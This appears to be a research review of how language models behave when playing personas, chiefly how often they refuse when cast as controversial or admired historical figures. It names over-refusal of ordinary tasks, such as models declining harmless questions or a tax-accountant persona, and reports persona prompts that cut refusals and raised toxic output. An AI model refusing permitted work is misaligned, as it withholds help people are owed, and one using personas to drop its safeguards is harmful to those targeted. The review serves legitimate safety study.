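The closest work on history is about recent events. In *Who Holds the Pen?*, Lamia, Hossain and Khan (2025) collected 197 events from January 2000 to February 2025 and had GPT-4o describe each one as two personas, one directly affected by the event and one not. For a 2019 mine collapse in Afghanistan, the personas were a survivor and a government official. For the 2022 US Supreme Court ruling that ended federal protection for abortion rights, they were a woman seeking an abortion and a pro-life advocate. All the personas were roles like these, not named people.

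Lamia and colleagues use the term "identity distortion" for portraits that give too much weight to a persona's defining traits, leaving the speaker recognisable but reduced. They measured this with the CoMPosT method. A classifier distinguished the directly affected personas' accounts from neutral ones with 92.3% accuracy, and the indirectly affected personas' accounts with 94.9%. Exaggeration averaged 0.458 for the directly affected and 0.384 for the indirectly affected. If the differences between the paired scores follow a bell curve, the directly affected persona scored higher in about two-thirds of the events. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash showed slightly larger gaps.

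It is unclear how much of this exaggeration is distortion. A real survivor of a mine collapse would probably talk more about personal experience than an official would, and the study had no accounts from real survivors for comparison. It also had no human judges, and Lamia and colleagues accept that the score may count expressive writing as exaggeration. The persona "survivor of the mine collapse" mentions the event, so the model could describe the collapse even when the prompt gave only the persona. This blurs the difference between persona and topic that the score relies on.

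The study also used a language program to estimate the probability that the two accounts of an event contradicted each other. This probability averaged only 0.07 but reached 0.83 for one event. Lamia and colleagues report that the average is significantly above zero, but this means little because a probability can't be negative. The strongest contradictions were in military, political and moral disputes, such as the Illinois governor's decision in 2003 to commute 167 death sentences. The study found no significant difference in toxic language between the two kinds of persona. As with the marked words, a portrait can be exaggerated without being offensive, so a filter for abuse would probably miss it.

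### How far this applies to famous people

There is some evidence that models treat famous people as more than members of a group. Cao and Kosinski found that GPT-3's representations of names held information about personality that went beyond demographics. In the hiring study by Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, a figure's sex did not determine the model's choices. Playing Elizabeth I and playing Wollstonecraft shifted those choices in opposite directions, and the model divided jobs by sex about as much when playing Curie as when playing Einstein. That study covers only decisions, so it cannot show how a simulated Curie would talk about herself.

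Models are probably more likely to flatten well-documented people into their reputations than into group stereotypes. When little is recorded about a person, a model may fall back on what it associates with that person's group. There seems to be no published test of whether models flatten named women more than comparable men, or named people from minorities or from outside the West more than others.

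Sacagawea, the Shoshone woman who helped guide the Lewis and Clark expedition, would be a good case to test. She left no writings, and most of what is known about her comes from the journals of the men she travelled with. *Should Students Chat With AI Versions of Historical Figures?* (Young, 2024) describes a film by Lynn Rogoff that lets viewers talk to a simulated Sacagawea. When a question goes beyond the few recorded facts, the model has to base its answer on something else, possibly general ideas about Native American women.

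Young raises the risk of stereotypes but does not test for it. Jared Ten Brink, a doctoral student in education and a member of the Nottawaseppi Huron Band of the Potawatomi, told Young he wanted pupils to read primary sources without "the filter of a chatbot". Rogoff hopes talking to the chatbot will make pupils curious enough to read them. But the journals that describe Sacagawea are also other people's accounts of her.

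Tubman is famous, but she could not read or write, and her words survive mainly through people who interviewed her. In July 2023, the *Washington Post* published an interview with the simulated Tubman on Khanmigo, which led to an argument about AI and Black history, as 21Ninety reported. One interview is not enough to show whether the model stereotypes her. That would require repeated conversations and comparisons with other simulated figures and with the surviving accounts of her speech.

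A model can also avoid stereotyping a person by declining to portray them, an option Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky suggested for demographic personas. In *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), the model HER-32B sometimes refused to introduce itself as a person with an intellectual disability, citing policies against stereotyped depictions of vulnerable groups. But the refusal also leaves that person out of the simulation.

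## Are controversial figures refused more often than admired ones?

In the hiring study, a few controversial names produced far more refusals than admired ones. When Llama 3.1 8B played Hitler, it declined to choose between Mr. X and Ms. X for almost every job ad, but when it played Shakespeare, it nearly always chose. By contrast, in an earlier study that asked ChatGPT for hostile remarks, the model refused less often when it played dictators than when it played businesspeople. The two tasks are so different that both results could be right.

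### Refusals in the hiring study

With no persona, Llama 3.1 made no clear choice for 5.88% of the 332,044 ads. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi report these rates for particular figures:

| Persona | Refusal rate | Ads with no choice |
|---|---|---|
| Adolf Hitler | 98.81% | about 328,000 |
| Joseph Stalin | 57.41% | about 191,000 |
| Margaret Sanger | 47.68% | about 158,000 |
| None | 5.88% | about 20,000 |
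| William Shakespeare, Steven Spielberg, Eleanor Roosevelt, Elvis Presley | below 1% | fewer than 3,400 each |

They also describe Mao's refusal rate as high, but show it only in a chart. It must be below 47.68%, because they say Hitler, Stalin and Sanger have the three highest rates.

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi counted a reply as a refusal if it contained both "Mr." and "Ms." or neither. This rule can miss refusals and can also count choices as refusals. "I cannot favour Mr. X" would count as choosing the man, and "Comrade X" from a simulated Stalin would count as a refusal. They do not report how often the rule misclassified a reply, but their description suggests that most of the refusals were real. As Hitler, the model said it would not "promote Hitler's ideology". As Stalin, Sanger or Mao, it mostly objected to discriminating between the applicants.

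The callback rates leave out every ad the model declined to answer. Out of every 1,000 ads, the model playing Sanger made no choice for 477, chose Ms. X for 497 and chose Mr. X for 26. Its female callback rate of 95% is 497 out of 523, so it covers only about half the ads. If the model had answered the other 477, the rate could have been anywhere between 50% and 97%. Eleanor Roosevelt's callback rate is almost the same as Sanger's, but it covers more than 99% of the ads.

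The evidence that controversy itself raises refusals is weaker than it appears from the table. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi discuss refusals for only eight of the 99 figures, and they did not test whether a figure's reputation predicts the refusal rate. Genghis Khan, Lenin and Machiavelli, who are also on the list, all had lower refusal rates than Sanger.

The model's own personality ratings do not settle the question either. It rated Stalin 3.65 out of 7 for agreeableness and Elvis 3.7, although it refused more than half of the ads as Stalin and almost none as Elvis. The ratings for emotional stability separate the eight figures better, with Hitler, Stalin, Mao and Sanger between 2.3 and 3.55 and the four figures with few refusals between 5.1 and 5.9. But these are extreme cases, and the ratings are doubtful.

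Describing a personality without naming anyone can also raise the refusal rate. When the prompt described a selfish, immoral and distrustful person, the model refused 63.95% of the ads, more than it did as Stalin. The rate rose to 26.6% for a careless person and 25.15% for an anxious one.

If the model should have declined to choose between the applicants, the admired names made its behaviour worse. As Shakespeare, it chose one for at least 16,000 more ads than it did with no persona. This fits Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's view that such names weaken a model's safeguards, but the safeguard was already weak, since the model chose an applicant for 94% of the ads with no persona. Some of the choices also may not have been wrong, since a person who has to pick one of two equal candidates might reasonably toss a coin.

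Only Llama 3.1 played the historical figures. Without a persona, the other five models in the study refused between almost none and 1.51% of the ads, and it is unknown whether playing Hitler would have changed those rates.

### Requests for hostile remarks

Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in *Toxicity in CHATGPT*. In March 2023, they tested 90 personas on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then available to developers as ChatGPT. The personas were 69 historical figures, 12 ordinary names such as "Yumi from Japan", and nine descriptions such as "a bad person". In the system prompt, they told the model to speak exactly like the persona and copy its style and choice of words.

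The researchers then asked the model to say something bad about each of more than 120 targets, including countries, religions, professions, sexual orientations and ordinary words such as "walking". They collected five answers for every combination of persona and target.

Their main measure of refusals is the probability of responding, the share of answers that are not refusals. A high value therefore means few refusals:

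refusal rate = 1 − probability of responding

They also measured toxicity with Perspective, a Google tool that scores text from 0 to 1 for how rude or disrespectful it is. For each combination, they used the highest score among the answers.

| Persona | Probability of responding | Refusal rate | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 87% | 0.11 |
| "A good person" | 0.17 | 83% | 0.06 |
| "A normal person" | 0.38 | 62% | 0.14 |
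| Nelson Mandela | 0.42 | 58% | 0.13 |
| Businesspeople | 0.52 | 48% | 0.15 |
| Jawaharlal Nehru | 0.54 | 46% | 0.14 |
| Sportspeople | 0.55 | 45% | 0.24 |
| Politicians in democracies | 0.59 | 41% | 0.18 |
| Pierre Trudeau | 0.64 | 36% | 0.20 |
| Journalists | 0.70 | 30% | 0.29 |
| Winston Churchill | 0.74 | 26% | 0.23 |
| Richard Nixon | 0.75 | 25% | 0.35 |
| Dictators | 0.86 | 14% | 0.40 |
| "A bad person" | 0.96 | 4% | 0.62 |

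Hitler, Stalin and Mao are three of the four figures that Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi single out for high refusal rates, but here they are among the dictators, the group with the fewest refusals. The 0.86 is an average for 15 rulers, from Julius Caesar to Saddam Hussein, so Hitler's own rate could be quite different.

Reputation does not explain every difference between the politicians. Churchill, whom many people admire, has almost the same probability of responding as Nixon, who resigned over Watergate, though their toxicity scores are further apart.

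To compare toxicity with reputation, Deshpande and colleagues asked a model for the probability that each persona was "good" or "bad". ChatGPT often declined to answer, so they used an older model, text-davinci-003. The correlation between a persona's "bad" rating and its toxicity was 0.7, which means the rating accounts for about half of the variation in toxicity. They do not say whether the personas in this comparison included descriptions such as "a bad person", which would strengthen the correlation.

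The 0.7 is weaker evidence about refusals because it is a correlation with toxicity. The way the study calculated the two measures also links them. If every hostile reply were equally likely to get any score between 0 and 0.5, a persona that answered one of five attempts would have an average highest score of 0.25, while one that answered four would average 0.40, even though its replies were no nastier. Part of the dictators' high toxicity may therefore come from answering more often.

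Male personas responded slightly more often than female ones (0.67 against 0.63) and had higher toxicity (0.26 against 0.22). The toxicity difference is statistically significant, but readers should treat such small gaps with some caution. The study gives journalists an overall response probability of 0.70, although conservative and liberal journalists both have 0.74. The list of personas, which ChatGPT helped to write, also includes M. Stanton Evans, a man, among the conservative women journalists.

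The wording of the request mattered as much as the persona. Averaged over the personas, the model almost always answered when asked to say "something" or something good about a target. It answered with probability 0.87 when asked to say "something negative" and 0.53 when asked to say "something harmful". This 0.34 difference is as large as the difference between dictators and businesspeople.

ChatGPT refused less often when it was given a persona, and *PersonaHate* (2026) found the same for three newer commercial models asked to write hateful text.

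### What could reverse the pattern

| | Choosing an applicant | Making a hostile remark |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024 | gpt-3.5-turbo, in March 2023 |
| Persona prompt | "Imagine you are…", before the question | "Speak exactly like…", in the system prompt |
| Refusals with no persona | 5.88% | 87% |
| Refusals as admired figures | below 1% for four names | 58% for Mandela |
| Refusals as controversial figures | 48% to 99% for the three highest | 14% on average for dictators |

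In both studies, models refused less often when playing admired figures. Shakespeare and Eleanor Roosevelt lowered the refusal rate in the hiring task, and Mandela lowered it when the researchers asked for hostile remarks. The studies disagree about controversial figures, who raised the rate in one and lowered it even more than admired figures did in the other.

The two tasks had different baseline refusal rates, which explains some of this. Without a persona, ChatGPT refused 87% of the requests for hostile remarks, so Hitler's name could have raised the rate by at most 13 points. In the hiring task, his name could have lowered the rate by at most six points. But the baselines do not explain why ChatGPT refused less often as a dictator than as a businessperson.

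This is most likely because of the task. A hostile remark suits a dictator, so the same answer keeps the model in character and does what the user asks. Choosing someone to interview does not require the model to act like Stalin.

Differences in how the studies count refusals could also reverse the pattern. If a simulated Stalin ignored both applicants and ranted about class enemies, the hiring study would count the reply as a refusal, while the ChatGPT study would count it as a response. This probably explains only a small part of the difference between the results, because Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found that most of the refusals as Stalin were objections to discrimination.

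The effect of the persona prompt's wording is less clear. Deshpande and colleagues found that rewording the prompt made little difference to ChatGPT's answers. But when Berczi and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 as Voldemort, telling it to answer in character changed its behavior much more than giving it only the name.

The models may also differ. With no persona, even Llama 3, the version just before Llama 3.1, refused only 0.05% of the job ads. Running both tasks on one model would show how much of the reversal comes from the task. The test could use the seven people who appear in both studies: Hitler, Stalin, Mao, Genghis Khan, Churchill, Reagan and Mandela.

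### Political figures on ordinary questions

Evidence from other models partly supports the hiring result. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) gave seven models 162 personas, including political figures. They asked the models questions about knowledge, social bias and personal attitudes, and had them rate how offensive or racist tweets were. None of these tasks required a hostile remark.

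They also tested "helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it to measure how much refusal rates vary when only the wording of the persona changes. They called a category of personas uneven if its refusal rates varied more than those of the 30 assistants. Political figures, ideologies and specific professions were uneven in all seven models.

Hitler had the highest average refusal rate of the political figures, at 12.09%, followed by Jörg Haider, the Austrian far-right politician, at 8.80%. This pattern matches the hiring study, but Hitler's rate is far below the 98.81% there.

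The differences were much larger for GPT-4 on the attitude questions. It refused 97.85% of the time when playing Haider but only 22.82% when playing Rosa Luxemburg, the revolutionary socialist. Its stated reason, that it could not answer as Haider "or any other real person", would apply equally to Luxemburg. Luxemburg is also controversial, so controversy alone cannot explain the gap.

Luz de Araujo and Roth think refusing some political figures more often is arguably "a feature not a bug", because those personas may lead to harmful answers. They are more worried about differences in refusals between demographic personas. Averaged over the models, the refusal rate was 9.02% for "black person" and 4.31% for "white person".

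Some differences in refusal rates seem to depend mostly on wording. Gemma 7B refused 28.73% of the time when playing a "black person" but 3% when playing an "african-american person", though the two terms describe nearly the same group. So some differences between historical figures may also have little to do with their reputations.

### Do newer models refuse less?

Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, tested whether personas cause false refusals in 16 open models. Their 15 personas were demographic, such as "a Muslim person" or "a woman", and included no historical figures. The models had to predict how each persona would classify a text. On average, they refused 1.37% of the time when the task was judging whether one sentence follows from another, 5.64% when it was rating politeness and 14.68% when it was rating offensiveness.

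Adding a persona often raised the refusal rate for requests about offensiveness. For Llama 3 8B, the rate rose by 14 percentage points. Qwen 1.5 32B refused 17.27% of these requests with a persona and none without one.

Refusals fell sharply in newer versions of some models. On offensiveness, the refusal rate was 87.36% for Llama 2 13B, 6.12% for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.10% for Llama 3.2 3B. The newest Qwen models almost never refused. Refusals rose in Google's Gemma, from 0.19% for the first 7B model to 13.18% for Gemma 2 9B.

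Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that personas matter less as models become more capable. Their results fit a trend across model generations better than a trend with capability, because Llama 3.2 3B is newer than Llama 3.1 8B but much smaller. Gemma fits neither trend.

Overall, the choice of model had the largest effect on refusals, followed by the task, the persona and the wording of the prompt. But some wordings had a large effect. When the prompt did not require one of the available labels, Llama 3 8B refused 54.64% of the time on offensiveness, more than twice its average. The hiring prompt required "Mr. X" or "Ms. X" as an answer, so a more open question might have produced even more refusals.

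Llama 3.1 8B rarely refused when given a demographic persona, even on the most sensitive of the three tasks, but it refused 57% of job ads when playing Stalin. Although the tasks are too different for a precise comparison, a general tendency to refuse personas would not explain that rate.

### The same personas in Chinese models

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, repeated much of the ChatGPT study with four Chinese models: Qwen-Turbo, Ernie 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Hunyuan. They translated the personas into Chinese and asked for remarks about 240 social groups, such as rural people and people from Liaoning province. The study produced more than 1.4 million answers.

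Hostile personas made the answers more toxic, as they did with ChatGPT. When the researchers asked Qwen for "something toxic", the persona "a hateful person" typically raised the toxicity score to about 9.4 times its level without a persona. In Hunyuan, which refused most often, even strongly negative personas usually raised it by no more than 30%. These scores exclude refusals, so they do not show whether such personas also lowered the refusal rate. The researchers also left out any persona they thought might be controversial or culturally inappropriate in China, which removed some of the people most useful for testing whether controversy affects refusals.

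Female personas had higher refusal rates than male ones wherever the difference was statistically significant. The difference was significant for all four negative wordings with Qwen, but only for "something harmful" with Ernie. ChatGPT also refused more often for female personas (37%) than for male ones (33%).

All four models also refused more often when the target of the remark was a group defined by race, religion, disability or sexual orientation than when it was a group defined by age or education. A fair comparison between two historical figures would therefore have to use the same targets for both.

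### How the counting changes the rate

The studies use different definitions of a refusal, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

| Study | What counts as a refusal |
|---|---|
| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | A reply with both "Mr." and "Ms.", or neither |
| Deshpande and colleagues | A reply that opens with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", or mentions a "language model" |
| Luz de Araujo and Roth | A reply that matches one of a set of text patterns |
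| Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues | A reply that opens with a phrase such as "I apologize" or "it is not ethical" |
| Liu and colleagues | A prompt for which a trained classifier labels all three replies as refusals |

Searching replies for a list of phrases is a simple way to detect refusals, but it can miss some. Liu and colleagues found refusals in 24.5% of a set of Qwen replies with a list of phrases, and in 29.5% of the same replies with their classifier. They checked 100 replies that only the classifier had labelled as refusals, and 98 were refusals. Deshpande and colleagues, however, checked 200 ChatGPT replies by hand and found no mistakes in the results from their own list.

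In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), the program used to detect refusals at first missed them because it searched for straight apostrophes and the model wrote curly ones.

Requiring all three replies to be refusals lowers the rate and can exaggerate differences between personas. Suppose each reply to a prompt is a refusal with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of three refusals is then:

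P(three refusals) = p³

For the ChatGPT results, this would reduce the refusal rate for businesspeople from 48% to about 11% and the rate for dictators from 14% to about 0.3%. Businesspeople would then be refused about 40 times as often as dictators, up from about three times as often. In practice the change would be smaller, because a model refuses some requests nearly every time and others hardly ever.

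*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested models on 38 topics with three personas. When the user asked directly for its opinion, Llama 4 Maverick refused in 29.8% of conversations, but it refused all three personas on only three topics (7.9%). Gemini 3.1 Pro refused in 8.8% of these conversations and did not refuse all three personas on any topic.

Liu and colleagues also sent some prompts ten times and report that the refusal rate fell with each repetition, from about 30% to below 20% for Qwen. Each request was a new conversation, so the model had no memory of earlier requests that could have changed its answer. The rate probably fell because it counts only prompts the model has refused every time so far, and that number can only stay the same or fall.

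### Tests from 2026

No published study seems to compare controversial and admired historical figures on a model released in 2026. Several 2026 studies test related questions, mostly on slightly older models, and their results are mixed.

One model refused a harmless task when asked to do it as a disreputable persona. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked models to play one of four personas while completing an 18-item questionnaire on topics such as whether the world is a safe place. One persona was a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected that persona in all 173 recorded attempts, saying that tax evasion is illegal, but answered every item as the other three. No other model in the study rejected any persona.

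This resembles Llama 3.1's refusals when asked to play Hitler, because the objection was to the persona rather than the questions. It also shows that the pattern can be specific to one model.

By contrast, *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* found fewer refusals with a persona than without one, on a task much closer to hiring. It used a classic psychology experiment in which people join a group for a trivial reason, such as preferring the painter Klee to Kandinsky, and then divide rewards between their own group and the other. In one version of the experiment, gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, refused 23.8% of the time with no persona, 2.5% with an agreeable persona, and 1.9% with a disagreeable one.

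In the hiring study, a disagreeable persona raised refusals from 5.88% to 63.95%. Both tasks involve favouring one group over another, so a difference in task alone may not explain why the effect reverses. The two models differ in size, developer and date, and the studies may also have described their disagreeable personas differently.

The topic of a prompt can affect refusals more than the persona does. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) put a biography of the user in the prompt and left the model in its ordinary role. Changing the user's race or ideology shifted the Llama models' refusal rates by 8 to 17 points. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of the prompts about abortion but only 2.5% of those about Ukraine. GPT-6 Luna also refused prompts about abortion most often, at 17%. If historical personas are similar, a model playing Stalin might answer readily on one topic and refuse on another.

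## Why would a controversial name make a model refuse?

According to Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, the model refuses in their hiring study because the persona and the hiring question together push its "internal risk scores above threshold", which activates its safety and fairness guardrails. On this account, the score stays low with Shakespeare or Elvis Presley, so the model picks an applicant.

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi interpret the refusals as the result of a risk score, but several other explanations fit the same results. The study does not measure a risk score or anything else about how the model rated each prompt's risk, and it does not describe a separate filter that could have produced such a score.

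A simple rule captures their idea. If n is the risk the model attaches to the name, t is the risk of the task and θ is the threshold, the model refuses when:

n + t > θ

The rule fits the hiring results but does not easily explain the results for hostile remarks. Insulting someone in the voice of a dictator combines a risky task with a risky name, yet ChatGPT refused less often when playing a dictator than when playing a businessperson. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that playing historical leaders reduced refusals in the Chinese model Qwen, most of all for dictators from before the year 1000. In DeepSeek, another Chinese model, playing historical dictators reduced refusals or made almost no difference. The rule could still hold if a hostile remark counts as less risky when it suits the character, but then the name and the task would no longer contribute separately.

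### Four other explanations

The name alone may trigger a refusal. If safety training taught the model to treat "Hitler" as a sign of a harmful request, the model would refuse whatever the task is, even when the prompt only mentions him. It would refuse less often if the prompt described an equally sinister person without naming them.

The model may instead be refusing to speak for an ideology. If so, it should refuse to play an anonymous fascist about as often as Hitler, but answer normally when a prompt mentions Hitler only in passing. The tests by Luz de Araujo and Roth give this some support. Across seven models, the average refusal rate was 10.53% for a "person with fascism ideology" and 12.09% for Hitler, while no other ideology had a rate above 3.85%. But "fascism" is also an alarming word, so the models may have reacted to the word rather than the ideology.

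A third possibility is that the persona makes the model more alert to harm in the task. Choosing between a man and a woman with the same skills is already questionable, and it may look worse when Stalin is choosing. The persona would then multiply the risk of the task, and the model would refuse when:

a × t > θ

Here a is how much the persona raises the model's sensitivity. For a harmless task, t is zero, so a × t is also zero and the model should answer no matter whom it is playing. Under the sum, a sufficiently notorious name could pass the threshold by itself, even when the task is harmless.

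Finally, the character's personality may make the model less likely to comply. A simulated tyrant might not want to help a stranger with recruitment. If this explanation is right, he would also refuse harmless tasks, and an unnamed character with the same temperament would refuse about as often as he does.

More than one of these could be right, and the cause may differ from one figure to another.

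### The reasons the model gave

When the model refused to "promote Hitler's ideology", it was objecting to the persona, because a question about a job interview doesn't call for Nazi views. When playing Stalin, Sanger and Mao, it objected to discrimination. This is consistent with a controversial name making the model more likely to see harm in a question, since it usually answered the same question when playing the other personas.

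These reasons are only a rough guide to why models refuse. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi do not report how often each reason appeared in the refusals, or quote a complete refusal for any of the four figures. The stated reason may also differ from what caused the refusal.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 sets of prompts that models decline, for reasons ranging from hate speech to missing information. Each set had its own pattern of internal activity. But when the researchers strengthened any one of these patterns, the models refused more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Refusal rates were similar whichever pattern they strengthened, and the choice mainly affected the form of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for more information.

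The objections to Hitler's ideology and to discrimination could therefore be much the same refusal, worded differently. This is a guess, because Joad and colleagues did not test personas.

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues list several reasons a model may give for refusing: it cannot do the task, it cannot adopt the persona, the content is inappropriate, or it needs more context. Some refusals give no reason. Sorting a few hundred of the model's refusals to answer as Stalin would show how often the stated reason was the persona and how often it was the question.

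### Personality descriptions without a name

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi used ten personality descriptions in place of names. Three of the descriptions clearly raised the refusal rate, and the model's replies suggest that it refused for different reasons.

The disagreeable description led to refusals for almost two-thirds of the ads, and the model often replied that it could not give an answer that "promotes or glorifies harmful or discriminatory behavior". The careless and anxious descriptions each led to refusals for about a quarter of the ads. The careless replies included "I wouldn't call anyone. Can't be bothered." One anxious reply was that the idea of a job interview "is already stressing me".

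The careless and anxious replies are in character, so they are good evidence that a persona's personality can change whether the model does a task. The disagreeable replies are out of character, because someone described as taking advantage of others and not caring about their feelings would hardly worry about being fair to Mr. X. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi suggest that these refusals may reflect a principled stance against bias. If so, the principles belong to the model's usual assistant character, since the disagreeable persona has no principles.

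The wording of the description may have triggered these refusals. It contains "immorality", "selfishness" and "arrogance", and the model could have reacted to those words much as it might react to a notorious name. This would also help explain why a disagreeable persona almost eliminated refusals in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*. That persona was "skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others", which suggests someone difficult more than someone immoral. Testing both descriptions on the same model and task would show whether immorality matters more than disagreeableness.

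The other seven descriptions all had low refusal rates, down to 0.75% for an extraverted person and 0.69% for a conscientious one. So the rates below 1% for Shakespeare and Elvis may have little to do with how much people admire them. Playing almost any unthreatening character seems to make this model less likely to refuse.

### Joyce, Hitler and agreeableness

If disagreeableness caused the refusals, figures whom the model rates as equally disagreeable should have similar refusal rates. The model gave James Joyce 3.35 out of 7 for agreeableness and Hitler 3.3. The study shows Joyce's refusal rate only in a chart, but it must be below Sanger's 47.68%, the third-highest rate, so it is at least 51 points lower than Hitler's.

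The same pattern appears in other historical figures. Beethoven, Rousseau and Lenin have lower agreeableness ratings than Hitler, and Mary Wollstonecraft has the same rating as Hitler, but all four have lower refusal rates than Sanger. Stalin, Sanger and Princess Diana all have an agreeableness rating of 3.65, but Diana has a lower refusal rate than the other two.

Emotional stability doesn't explain the refusals any better. Karl Marx has the lowest stability rating of all 99 figures (2.2), just below Stalin (2.3) and well below Hitler (2.9), but his refusal rate too is lower than Sanger's. The anxious persona complained of stress, whereas the refusals as Stalin were mostly about discrimination.

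These comparisons are stronger evidence against the ratings as an explanation for refusals than against character in general. The ratings are crude, and "agreeableness" covers different things in the two parts of the study. The model rated Joyce on whether he was warm or quarrelsome, but the disagreeable persona was also immoral and exploitative. So a quarrelsome novelist could score as low as Hitler without the model associating him with anything evil.

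Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi did not test whether the ratings predict refusals, although they have the data to do so. A separate rating of how cruel or immoral each person was would probably be more informative.

### Alarming words in harmless requests

Safety training can make a model refuse a request because of words that are harmless in context. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program but looks like a question about killing a snake.

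Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested how this happens. They trained models on harmful requests paired with refusals, then removed the harmful part of each request. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. An "uncensored" version of Llama 3 refused 3.63% of these cleaned-up requests before the training and all of them afterwards. Adding ordinary harmless requests to the training lowered the rate to 71.37%. It fell to 45.38% when the researchers reworded the cleaned-up requests to be much less like the originals.

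The models had learned to refuse partly in response to harmless details that accompanied harmful requests. A name could trigger refusals in the same way. If a model was trained to refuse many requests for Nazi propaganda, it might learn to refuse other requests that mention Hitler.

This explanation is less convincing for Sanger, whose name probably appears in far fewer harmful requests. It would also have to explain why the model refused more often as Sanger than as Lenin or Genghis Khan. Xue and colleagues did not test names, and the hiring study includes no information about which names appeared in Llama's safety training.

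Certain words in a prompt can trigger a refusal even when the user is trying to counter the harm. *Think Like a Person Before Responding* (2025) asked models to write replies opposing hateful messages. A model from Cohere was especially likely to refuse when a message contained explicit insults aimed at women. Sometimes it answered as the victim instead of writing the reply.

A persona's label may also make a model refuse. *A Woman is More Culturally Knowledgeable than A Man?* (2024) tested models on questions about social customs and concluded that they refused more often when playing people whom society regards as less desirable. But the models also refused to play a "White" person, and when they refused "Black", "White" and "Dark-skinned" personas, they said the request relied on harmful racial stereotypes.

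In the tests by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, the "black" and "white" personas had the two highest average refusal rates of the 15, at 14.67% and 12.34%. Any mention of race seems to have raised refusals, regardless of the group's social standing. A historical name might likewise cause refusals because it often appears in sensitive requests, even if the model would not rate the person poorly.

### Harm and refusal inside the model

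Researchers can look for something like a risk score in a model's internal activity. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that one pattern of activity largely controlled whether a model refused. Adding the pattern made models refuse harmless instructions. But the pattern may not be a risk score, because a model could have learned to refuse for other reasons.

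Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that the pattern for whether a request is harmful differs from the pattern for refusal. A model can represent a request as harmless and still refuse it. To tell the two patterns apart, they followed a harmless instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "No" or "Certainly". The model usually answered "No". Strengthening the harmfulness pattern changed the answer to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal pattern generally left it at "No".

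A reader commenting on a blog post about the work, also called *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal pattern may lead the model to produce words it uses to refuse. "No" could be one of those words, so although the test shows that the patterns have different effects, it is weaker evidence that the model's assessment of harm stayed the same when the refusal pattern became stronger.

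The harmfulness pattern is still the closest thing to the risk score that Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi describe, so it would be worth measuring on their prompts. If Stalin's name strengthened the refusal pattern but left the harmfulness pattern unchanged, the likely cause would be a learned reaction to the name. If harmfulness rose only when his name came with the choice between Mr. X and Ms. X, that would suggest that the persona makes the model more alert. The test would need to cover several kinds of harm, because Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness pattern varies with the type of risk.

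Evidence from a model's internals also suggests that a persona affects refusals. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) examines Llama 3.1 8B, the model from the hiring study, and finds that whether it expresses a refusal depends partly on how compliant its persona is. Zhong and Li studied a general trait and clearly harmful requests, so the result makes the character explanation more plausible but doesn't show that it applies to Stalin or Sanger.

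### A test that could separate the explanations

The hiring study varied the name but not the task, so it cannot show whether the name, the task or the combination caused the refusals. A better experiment would vary the name and the task separately.

The discriminatory task could stay as it is. A harmless task could use the same job ads but describe two applicants, only one of whom has the necessary experience, without giving their sex. It would have a right answer and give the model no obvious reason to refuse. A second harmless task could ask whether one sentence follows from another. Llama 3.1 8B refused only 0.04% of such questions when Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues gave it demographic personas, so even a small effect of Stalin's name would be easy to see.

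A test of why models refuse should include Hitler, Stalin, Mao and Sanger, along with Lenin and Genghis Khan, who are controversial but had lower refusal rates. Including Joyce would help test whether disagreeableness leads to refusals, and Shakespeare, Elvis and Eleanor Roosevelt would be admired figures for comparison. An invented name would show the effect of the words "Imagine you are" on their own.

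Researchers would test each figure with four kinds of prompt. In the first, the model plays the person by name, as in the original study. In the second, it keeps its ordinary role and the name appears only in passing, such as in a remark that someone left a biography of Stalin in the office. In the third, the model plays an unnamed person with the figure's political views, and in the fourth, an unnamed person with the figure's temperament. Researchers would have to check that the model does not recognise the figure in these last two, since a detailed enough description of Stalin would identify him almost as well as his name.

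Two studies of political topics show why the passing mention is worth including. In *Framing the Narrative*, the models did not play anyone, but some still declined the same question more often when the user's biography suggested that the user was conservative. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) give an example in which Qwen 2.5 32B refused to explain how to undermine the "One China" principle in favour of Taiwan, but answered a similar request about France and the European Union. To find out how much of this was a reaction to the topic, they reduced each request to a neutral question about whether the model could discuss that topic.

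They then calculated the share of refusals that disappeared. The same calculation would work for names:

S = 1 − (refusal rate when mentioned) / (refusal rate when played)

Suppose the model refuses 57% of the time when asked to play Stalin. If it still refuses 50% of the time when the prompt only mentions him, S is 0.12, and the name accounts for most of the refusals. If the rate drops to 6%, S is about 0.9, and the request to play him accounts for most of them.

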